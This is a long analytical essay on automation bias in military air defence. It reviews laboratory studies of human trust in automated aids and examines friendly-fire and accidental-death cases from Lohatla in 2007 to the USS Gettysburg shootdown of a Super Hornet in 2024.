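The larger survey gives better evidence of under-trust. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds, whatever the person's skill. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched in only 23% of the rounds with advice, so they kept their own answer more than half the time when an adviser disagreed. Keeping it did no harm on average, because the advice was no better than chance. But the participants didn't know that, and many preferred their own near-guess to the answer of an adviser that had supposedly been tested extensively.

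Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a case of under-trust, claiming that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the result. But the Navy's inquiry found that the crew misread and misreported correct data. Echo Battery's commanders are a better example of under-trust. They ignored fifteen missile symbols, and would probably have done so even if one had been a real missile.

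### From the laboratory to a crew under fire

None of these experiments tested working air-defence crews. Professionals might do better than students, but the evidence from other fields is not very reassuring. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who flew with modern electronic displays, using scenarios designed to give them opportunities for errors of omission and commission. Some pilots made such errors, and when they described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. Wrong computer suggestions have also made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them.

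A bigger difference is that laboratory participants usually have something reliable to check. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so anyone who followed a false instruction had ignored good evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check, but being more vigilant would not have told them more about why the IFF reply was missing. The experiments explain why people fail to use good information, which is only part of what went wrong in 2003.

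Errors are also much rarer in service than in the laboratory. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment gave a wrong instruction or missed an event 12 times in 100, whereas Patriot's two shootdowns occurred among tens of thousands of friendly flights. Parasuraman's team thought complacency could remain a problem even if automation were 99% to 100% reliable. If so, laboratory experiments may understate the danger, because a crew that has never seen an error has little reason to look for one.

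Crews may also die if they wrongly ignore a missile, so they can reasonably fire on weaker evidence than a student who only loses a point for wrongly ignoring the computer. Some shots that look like automation bias may therefore come from weighing the risks. No experiment with aircraft pictures can show how well people weigh such risks when they think a missile is about to hit them.

### What has reduced the errors

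Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught others about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, participants made 3.25 of six possible errors of commission and missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce.

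Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person had a measurable effect on either kind of error, and ordering people to check did not help significantly. People who had learned about the two kinds of error obeyed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84. They missed just as many unannounced events, but the reduction gives some support to the Army's decision after 2003 to teach crews that Patriot can be wrong.

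The co-pilots' failure is limited evidence against using a second person, because they had 75 multiplication problems to solve while they helped to monitor, and they watched the same display as the pilot. A reviewer with no other work, or with information from a different radar, might do much better. The crews who shot down the F/A-18 already had several people looking at the same false track.

Holding people responsible for mistakes is another common proposal. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots and found that it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. It is therefore doubtful that a reprimand like the one proposed for Patriot's tactical director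 would make later crews more careful.

Designers can also show how confident the machine is. Cadets responded to that kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Young people in the public sample changed theirs at almost equal rates, 11.7% and 11.4%. But the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows that some people pay attention to confidence, not that it helps them catch errors. A confidence display would have helped the Patriot crews only if the confidence shown had dropped for the false tracks.

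Explanations of the machine's reasoning have mixed effects. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people think critically and check the result independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A crew with one minute to decide would not have time to use a long explanation.

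Varied reliability has the strongest measured effect of these remedies. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera also found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Instructors could vary how often a simulator fails without making the weapon less reliable in combat, and they could include false missiles as well as missed ones. Parasuraman and colleagues varied only how many faults the computer missed, so they did not test how well people learn to reject false alarms, which were the main Patriot problem. Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore a system altogether. Echo Battery's crew knew about false tracks but still believed an unfamiliar one, so training would need to include many kinds of false tracks, mixed with enough real missiles that a crew could not do well by doubting everything.

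## A gun malfunction and three missile errors, 2007 to 2020

Researchers who run experiments on supervision assume that a person who notices the machine's mistake can still stop it. At Lohatla in South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers in a burst that ended before anyone could have reacted. In three later shootdowns, off Syria, in Kashmir and near Tehran, the missiles worked as far as the public evidence shows, but the people who launched them had misidentified the aircraft. Someone with better information could in principle have prevented those three shootdowns, but not the deaths at Lohatla.

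### Lohatla, 12 October 2007 (comparison case)

The Oerlikon GDF-005, which South African soldiers call the Mark V, is a towed gun with two 35 mm barrels. That morning an air-defence battery was using live ammunition for the first time in its exercise. In his statement to parliament as defence minister, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, Lekota (2007) described eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, all facing the same way and firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

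The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the other guns carried on, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. In a written statement, Lekota reported 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), he told parliament it was an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. The gun's rate of fire is usually given as about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, or nine a second. At that rate, eight shells take just under a second and 20 take a little over two, while an eighth of a second is enough for only one or two. The burst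 therefore probably lasted between one and two seconds.

The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) gave a very different account. It described a computerised gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer tried to stop it. Emptying them would take nearly half a minute with both barrels firing together. The minister's figures rule out firing for that long and leave no time for anyone to intervene.

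Many people first suspected the computer. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on two upgrades of the army's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the model was not designed for fully automatic control. The arms embargo on South Africa kept Oerlikon out of the upgrade, and Young suspected that the army's suppliers had rushed the software and left out safeguards.

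Young knew the trials at first hand, but they took place about ten years earlier, and he had not examined the gun that killed the soldiers. Lekota said the crews had set all the guns to manual that day, meaning they aimed each gun at the target and then clamped its barrel in position. In the other setting, "electric", a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew has set in advance. The manual setting counts against the idea that a computer was aiming the gun, but it also meant that no computer was keeping the barrels within those boundaries.

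Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, thought a simple mechanical failure was more likely. He suggested that a jammed shell might have gone off and ignited other ammunition, sending the turret spinning, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

The army's board of inquiry, led by a retired general, blamed a different mechanical failure. It found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever on the hand-and-motor drive, Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests, and the army took the guns out of service in the meantime. Army Technology, a trade publication,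 later called the fault a design flaw.

The board's explanation is the best available, because it is based on an inspection of the guns and other guns had the same damage. A broken connection might have left the lever at "manual" while a motor could still turn the gun, though this is an inference and Lekota did not describe the sequence. The crew had just started shooting again, so the firing is easier to explain than the clamp's failure to hold.

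The board and the police both ruled out negligence, according to Engelbrecht, but Young was sure there had been some. He believed nobody had fitted the end-stops, which limit how far the gun can turn and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it goes too far. He and the board could both be right, since the broken pin would explain why the gun began to swing and the missing stops would explain why it reached the next crew.

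Outsiders cannot check this because the ministry did not release the full report. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that Lekota's spokesman had called its release unlikely. Under a later minister, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald was still asking about the safety pins that should have limited the gun's arc, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

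The software theory still appears in work published since the inquiry. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, attribute the deaths to a "robotic anti-aircraft cannon" and a possible software failure. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, open by describing Lohatla as a landmark in understanding automated weapons. They write that people believed the cause was a software error, mention that it might have been mechanical, and conclude that with such weapons anyone could be a target.

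None of the evidence supports the idea that the gun chose its victims. Its crew had aimed it by hand at targets on the ground, and its task that day did not involve finding or identifying anything. It hit soldiers because they were standing in a row beside it. If software did play some part, the fault would have been in motor control, which is a serious defect but unrelated to selecting targets.

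A person needs about a second to react to a surprise, even with a hand on the switch, so supervision could have saved few, if any, of the victims. A different gun design and range layout might have saved them. Working end-stops would have kept the barrels pointing downrange. The army might have inspected the pins if it had heard about the failure abroad, and the crew could have fired the repaired gun alone before anyone stood in line with it.

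### The Russian Il-20, 17 September 2018

The remaining cases began with a decision to shoot at something. Late on 17 September 2018, a Syrian S-200 missile hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane off Latakia and killed all 15 people aboard, according to *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft*, from the American think tank CSIS. Russia was Syria's ally, and the plane was returning to the Russian air base at Hmeymim. Israeli F-16s had been attacking nearby targets linked to arms for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The crew of an S-200, a system from the 1960s, choose the target and launch the missile themselves, so automation matters here mostly after launch.

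Russian defence ministry spokesman Igor Konashenkov blamed Israel the next day. He claimed the F-16 pilots had used the Il-20 as cover and that the missile hit the Il-20 because it reflected radar far more strongly than the jets, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russian officials also complained that Israel had warned them only about a minute before the attack. The Israeli military replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians launched the missile, and that Syrian crews had fired indiscriminately without checking for Russian aircraft.

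A missile can change targets in the way Konashenkov described, because the S-200 has no radar transmitter of its own. A radar on the ground keeps a beam on the target, and a receiver in the missile's nose steers towards the reflection. If two aircraft are in the beam, the receiver picks up both. The strength of each reflection at the missile is roughly proportional to

σ / (R₁² × R₂²)

where σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects radar), R₁ is its distance from the ground radar and R₂ is its distance from the missile. Suppose, for illustration, that the Il-20 reflected 25 times as strongly as an F-16 and that both were equally far from the ground radar. The F-16's reflection would be the stronger of the two only if the missile were more than five times closer to the F-16.

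Besides signal strength, the receiver uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that depends on how fast an object is approaching, and can reject a reflection whose shift is wrong. An F-16 and a four-engined propeller plane such as the Il-20 usually fly at quite different speeds, so they would be hard to separate only if their courses gave them similar speeds relative to the radar and missile, for instance if the faster jet were flying partly across the beam. In that case the missile could have switched from one to the other, but a simpler possibility is that the Syrian crew mistook the Il-20 for an attacker and pointed the beam at it from the start.

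A week after the loss, Konashenkov presented data from a Russian S-400 air-defence radar at Hmeymim to rebut the Israeli statement, TASS reported. TASS also reported that he pointed to a change in one F-16's track number as proof that the jet had changed direction and height immediately after the Il-20 was hit. A tracking system assigns a new number when it stops treating an object as the same one, which can happen after a sharp turn but also after a short gap in radar contact.

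Early reports differ even on the time of the Israeli attack. TASS put it at about 22:00 and The Defense Post at around 23:00 local time, a gap that time zones do not explain, since Moscow and Syria were in the same one that month. Whether the F-16s could have been home when the Syrians fired depends on how much time had passed since the attack. The public evidence does not settle the question, and both governments had strong reasons to present events in their own favour.

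Russia's response suggests that the main weakness was that Syrian crews could not reliably identify Russian aircraft. On 24 September its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Syrian command posts would receive automated control equipment so that they could do so. This weakness matters on either government's account, because a crew who knew that an Il-20 was coming in to land could have held fire while Israeli jets were near it, and would not have picked it as a target. After launch they could still have switched off the beam, leaving the missile with nothing to follow, but only if they had realised that the missile was heading for the wrong aircraft.

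### The Mi-17 near Budgam, 27 February 2019

Five months later, an Indian unit shot down a helicopter from the air base it was defending. India had bombed a camp in Pakistan the day before, and fighters from the two countries were in combat about 100 km away. The helicopter, an Indian Air Force Mi-17, crashed near Budgam within ten minutes of taking off from Srinagar, killing six air force personnel and a civilian, according to The Week (2020). After nearly eight months, a court of inquiry concluded that one of the air force's own missiles, from an Israeli-made Spyder system, had hit it. Scroll.in reported that the head of the air force publicly accepted this and called it "our big mistake".

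The inquiry's detailed findings are known only from press reports, many citing unnamed officials. The Wire reported that the helicopter's IFF was switched off, that there were "vital gaps" in communication between ground staff and the crew, and that people had violated standard procedures. According to The Hindu, the unit took the helicopter for an enemy aircraft because its IFF was off and an air battle was under way. The air force's safe corridors could still have protected the helicopter, but only if the crew used one and the missile unit checked the helicopter's track against it.

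The inquiry blamed two officers, the base's chief operations officer and its senior air traffic control officer, a source told ThePrint. It makes sense that the second was an air traffic controller, because his staff had reason to know that a helicopter was in the air. At Srinagar this information was available on the same base, whereas the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked a proper link to its battalion.

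Global Village Space, a Pakistani outlet with an obvious interest in embarrassing India, reported that the helicopter was talking to air traffic control when the missile hit it. Its unnamed sources also claimed that the operators thought it was an unmanned aircraft, and that the air force's command network had not marked it as hostile. On its own this is weak evidence. The mistake is plausible, however, because a helicopter flies far too slowly to be mistaken for a fighter on radar, but it could be mistaken for a drone. If the claim about the network is true, the unit fired without the confirmation the network was meant to provide.

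The same outlet and ThePrint describe the helicopter as approaching the base, while other accounts describe it as leaving. Both would be right if it had turned back. An unidentified aircraft flying towards the base would have looked more dangerous than one flying away.

None of these reports gives the time available for the decision. A Mi-17 cruising at about 230 km an hour would take roughly four minutes to cover 15 km, which is long enough to ask air traffic control whether any friendly aircraft were in the area. The officers may have had less time if they noticed the helicopter late, and they had good reason to expect an attack on the base that morning. Even so, asking air traffic control could have prevented the shot, and would have been a better way to identify the helicopter than watching the radar screen.

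The inquiry found that the chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, had decided to shoot. The Hindu reported that in April 2023, while his case was still before the High Court, a court-martial ruled that he should be dismissed, subject to confirmation. Chowdhury and a second officer had earlier challenged the inquiry before the Armed Forces Tribunal, which ruled that the air force had convened it correctly, according to The Tribune's *Court of inquiry into Mi-17 chopper case upheld*. That ruling concerned procedure, so it adds no evidence about the cause. If the crash was a "system failure", as ThePrint's source had called it, dismissing one officer would not fix most of what went wrong.

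### Flight 752, 8 January 2020 (comparison case, civilian victims)

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were on alert for a counter-attack, but the government left Iranian airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two short-range missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft for three days before they admitted that Iran had shot it down.

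Iran's civil aviation authority published its final report in March 2021. According to its investigators, the crew had moved their launcher, a Russian-made Tor, and had not properly realigned its radar with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. A radar misaligned in this way still correctly measures an object's distance, height and speed, and whether it is getting closer, but the direction the object is coming from and its heading are both wrong by the same angle. The airliner was flying north-west from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be coming from the south-west towards the capital.

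According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire if he had no contact and no order. He decided the aircraft was a threat and fired less than a minute after detecting it. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

The rules for the battery that shot down the Tornado had allowed its crew to fire in self-defence without permission. The Iranian rule was safer for airliners because it barred the operator from firing if he heard nothing from headquarters. But it worked only if he obeyed it while believing that a missile was heading for Tehran. Iran could have designed the launcher not to fire without a signal from headquarters, but an enemy could then have disarmed the unit by cutting the link.

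The misalignment also explains less than it seems to, because the height and speed data were correct. A cruise missile usually stays low rather than climbing steadily like an airliner after take-off. The crew of USS Vincennes also had correct height data on an airliner that they believed was attacking.

Canada lost many citizens and residents on the flight, and its Transportation Safety Board complained that Iran had described a sequence of errors without explaining their causes or offering much evidence. The board wanted to know why the unit had made so many mistakes, and why airliners were still taking off beside air defences on high alert. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had objected to inconsistencies in Iran's explanations the month before.

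Whether the shot was a mistake is also in dispute. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the attack had probably been intentional, but Iran did not defend the case, so nobody challenged the evidence from the victims' families. A month later a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence of premeditation, though it still held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, including for leaving the airspace open. The team could not examine the launcher or question the operator, but it had access to Canadian intelligence and considered competing explanations, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the court's.

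If the Iranian account of the radar is true, the operator could not have discovered the misalignment by studying that one target, because a wrongly placed target looks much like a correctly placed one. The crew could have found the error before they faced a possible target by checking the radar against aircraft whose positions they already knew. Any airliner that left the airport after the launcher moved would have appeared away from the normal departure route.

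## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea as they were returning to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other. Gettysburg's crew had much more help than the operator who shot down flight 752, who had one misaligned radar and no contact with his headquarters. They had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, their captain personally decided whether to fire, and an admiral's staff on Truman could overrule him.

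On 4 December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page command investigation with large parts blacked out. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), gives three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, although journalists who read the investigation found a good deal about it there.

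### The night in minutes

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. Truman's strike group launched its first attack on them that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. An official told TWZ that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Real cruise missiles had therefore been flying at the group's ships recently when the crew mistook two jets for them.

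Commanders responded to the attack by reassigning some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives most of the times below. Assuming the article uses one clock throughout, they are in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time, which is three hours behind Yemen.

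| Zulu time, 21 December | Time in Yemen | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | About 20:00, 21 December | The strike group launches its attack on Houthi targets. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | About 21:00 to just after midnight | Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, is down. |
| 23:25 | 02:25, 22 December | Gettysburg fires its first missile. The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. A voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us". |
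| 23:26 | 02:26 | Gettysburg fires its second missile. |
| Almost 23:30 | Almost 02:30 | The officer watching the battle for the admiral has still not ordered anyone to cease fire. |

The difference between Zulu and local time explains why the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* dates the incident to 21 December, while Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Central Command statement that dates it to the early morning of the 22nd. Some accounts put the shots shortly before 2 a.m. or at about 3 a.m. local time. The Zulu times are more reliable because they come from the investigation.

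The jet was coming in to land after a refuelling mission, although Central Command also said at first that it had just taken off (Fortune, 2024). Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and thought it was chasing a drone, until it reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit.

The second Super Hornet had refuelled from the first shortly before. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second jet's crew saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot used his afterburners to try to outrun the missile and asked his weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful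 Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at 100 feet.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the second missile "deactivated" before impact. If someone on Gettysburg had switched it off, that would be a late but successful intervention. But no other account mentions anyone doing so, and the aircrew described only a burnt-out motor and a missile that fell into the sea, so it is more likely that the missile missed.

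Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it. The reason is not publicly known. Someone may have realised the mistake, or the crew may have had no chance to shoot.

### What had failed, and who knew

The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew then took them for anti-ship missiles. Several systems should have prevented this, starting with IFF. Super Hornets carry the encrypted Mode 5, but Gettysburg's IFF equipment had failed on and off throughout the deployment. According to the investigation, as quoted by TWZ, the screens sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies, and the equipment sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the ship's other sensors.

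An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew that saw IFF working an hour ago will probably treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, whereas a crew whose IFF has stopped working knows to look for other evidence. Several members of Gettysburg's crew told investigators that IFF failed frequently, so the problem was known on board, but the people on duty when the ship fired did not know that it was malfunctioning. The watch in the combat information centre, from which the crew fights the ship, had been changing over as the jets headed home, and apparently nobody passed the warning on.

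Responsibility for the IFF faults also extended beyond the ship. According to TWZ, the crew did not properly report them up the chain of command, while Air Force Times writes that the strike group left them largely unaddressed. Both accounts could be true if the admiral's staff knew of some failures but not how common they were.

Link 16 was another way to recognise the jets. Aircraft on this network regularly broadcast their identity and position, so a ship does not have to query them. Gettysburg's connection had been getting worse for weeks, and its crew must have noticed the three-hour outage that evening. But the outage ended more than two hours before the first shot, so it cannot fully explain why the jets were "unknown". The investigators separately list a problem with the self-identification messages among the ship's deficiencies.

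Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offers two possible explanations in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, and also that self-identification messages were getting stuck in the cruiser's computers. The strike group's lawyer saw the jets marked with friendly symbols, which fits the second explanation better because it suggests that their identity was reaching at least one display. But the staff might have identified the jets by other means.

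Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the Navy released its findings. The investigation later confirmed several of his points, including the IFF and Link 16 problems, which makes the rest of his account more believable but doesn't prove it.

A third system, CEC, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. According to Eyer, it was down that night, and the crew knew this but failed to report it. He believes a working CEC would have removed any chance of friendly fire, which is probably too strong a claim. One of Gettysburg's recurring faults was a failure to match IFF replies with CEC tracks, so even a working network might not have labelled the jets as friendly.

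The crew shut down part of the cruiser's radar coverage when a helicopter landed, a routine step because the beams could harm the aircraft. They restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. An aircraft that disappears from radar in this way may come back as a new track without its old identity. Eyer was told that one operator had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but that after the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. The crew knew they had reduced the coverage, but they seem to have missed that this could erase what they had already learned about an aircraft.

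An E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar plane, was overhead and might have filled the gap, but its radar was also having problems. The plane's crew presumably knew this, but it is not clear from the published findings whether anyone told Gettysburg.

The Aviationist states that "no mechanical failures contributed", but then lists malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. The statement may only reflect the Navy's summary, which leaves out the equipment. It is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings, because they listed the deficient condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made firing the wrong decision.

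Eyer's account suggests that some of the many systems in trouble that night failed for the same reason rather than by coincidence. IFF replies, self-identification messages and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators all passed through one part of Aegis, Command and Decision, and he was told that all three kinds could get stuck there. If he is right, a fault in one set of programs could block all three at once. The crew would then see what looked like several separate signs that the jets were not friendly, when the only problem was that the messages had not arrived.

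Eyer also claims that the Navy's engineers rushed the delivery of this software and did not tell the crew about its known faults. Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to receive a deep modernisation that included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The crew of the most advanced ship of its kind might well have expected better equipment than average.

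### The return plan

The plan for the night was another possible source of information for the crew, and it needed no electronics. Anyone who knew how many jets were out, when they were due and which way they would come back could have checked an unknown track against those details. But Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strike, even though it was responsible for the group's air defence. The watch team did not understand the timing of the attack or how the aircraft would return. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach all the units involved and the air-defence commander had not fully approved it.

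The mistaken belief that all friendly aircraft had landed probably did more harm than any single fault. If it were true, an unidentified object heading for the ships could hardly be friendly, and a crew would expect no IFF reply from it. Once the observers on Gettysburg accepted that false premise, the silence of the other systems seemed to support it.

Joint practice might have exposed such gaps, but the ships had spent little time together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shots. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a group exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. A strike group official told investigators that they ticked off one task and moved on to the next, and never got the chance to find out what did not work and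 try something else.

### What Aegis did and what people did

Aegis detected and tracked the jets and showed them on the crew's screens. According to Eyer, it automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every launch and prevents the ship from firing if it receives a correct reply. This is a strong safeguard when replies get through, but if a friendly jet's reply goes missing, Aegis allows the ship to fire, as it would at an enemy missile. The automatic check on the crew's decision therefore relied on the same faulty equipment that had already misled the crew.

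People at several stations identified the tracks, using what the computers showed them. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether Aegis suggested that the jets were missiles or an operator reached that conclusion first. Hodges then decided to engage. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired on its own. The case therefore tests whether a person's formal authority over each shot protects friendly aircraft, rather than what happens when a supervisor is too slow to stop an automatic shot. Hodges had that authority, as the captain of USS Vincennes had in 1988, and he used it to approve a shot based on a false description.

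The orders in force may have made approval more likely. Eyer explains that during an air attack, ships are supposed to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The crew does not need evidence that an aircraft is hostile, so every lost message counts in favour of firing. The rule makes sense when missiles are arriving and identification works, but it is very dangerous when identification has failed without the crew noticing.

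People also struggled to pass on what they knew. Eyer was told that a Gettysburg operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. If so, the operator had independent and correct evidence, and could have alerted others by saying it aloud. Someone on the carrier did say over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly but, according to Eyer, not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to take notice.

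The admiral's staff were a further safeguard. In the Navy's system of "command by negation", the captain running the air defence can act without asking permission, while the admiral, or the battle watch captain representing him, listens and can veto those actions. The staff supervised Hodges much as an operator supervises a weapon in automatic mode, and their silence allowed the engagement to continue. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to TWZ, others called for a ceasefire, but those calls went unheard or unheeded.

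### Whether the captain should have known

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to engage was wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had low situational awareness, and his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. The investigators also accepted that earlier actions and decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

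There is good evidence that people could have prevented the shots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time. The jets' height may have been part of that information. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* reproduces an early account from the aircrew, which puts the first jet at 17,000 feet and descending at about 300 knots. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly low over the sea. These figures need some caution, because Liberty Nation is an opinion site and mistook the heading "Fig's POV", meaning the pilot's point of view, for the aircraft's call sign. If they are right, the radar again showed a height that did not fit the supposed threat.

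But Hodges could not weigh an IFF reply that an earlier watch saw, or an identification stuck in a computer, unless someone told him about it, even if that information was "available" on the ship. The investigators partly answer this by holding him responsible for the state of his ship. They found that he was able to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and the crew's proficiency. On that view, his main mistake came before the attack, when he could have warned every watch that a missing IFF reply meant little, or insisted on a voice check before firing at an unknown track.

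That argument is fair for faults that his crew had seen for weeks, but weaker for software faults that nobody had disclosed to them. One captain's neglect cannot explain the same fault on many ships. A Navy surface officer told reporters that the problem connecting IFF with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Navy had found a number of flaws in Aegis software that put crews at risk.

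The software fault doesn't excuse the decision either. If most of those ships had the fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, something else must have gone wrong on Gettysburg. The most plausible causes are the crew's poor grasp of the return plan, the change of watch and the failure to speak up. The software made the jets harder to identify, and these human failures removed the crew's chances to compensate. Eyer, who is much more critical of the Navy than of Hodges, also thinks the crew might have averted the shot by following the ship's own procedures.

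The two shots should be judged separately. Before the first, Hodges apparently believed that his ships were under missile attack, and the redactions hide most of what he could see and how long he had. Before the second, the strike group's lawyer had noticed the friendly symbols, and someone had radioed for the shooting to stop. The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, but he had very little time. The published launch times are rounded to the minute, so the gap between the shots could have been anything from a few seconds to just under two minutes. The staff had a better chance to protect the third aircraft, and the almost five minutes without an order are hard to defend.

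Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, took some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its lack of proficiency. Only someone senior to the ship's officers could have seen all the risks together, from the shortened exercise to the faulty IFF, and decided that Gettysburg needed more help before it ran the air defence in battle.

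### The remedies

Senior officers told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to fix deficiencies in Aegis. They praised the speed of the manufacturers' work, but one said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems. The fleet-wide repair therefore appears to have been unfinished a year after the shootdown.

The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare, but has published little about what they involve. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for getting lessons from mishaps into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units.

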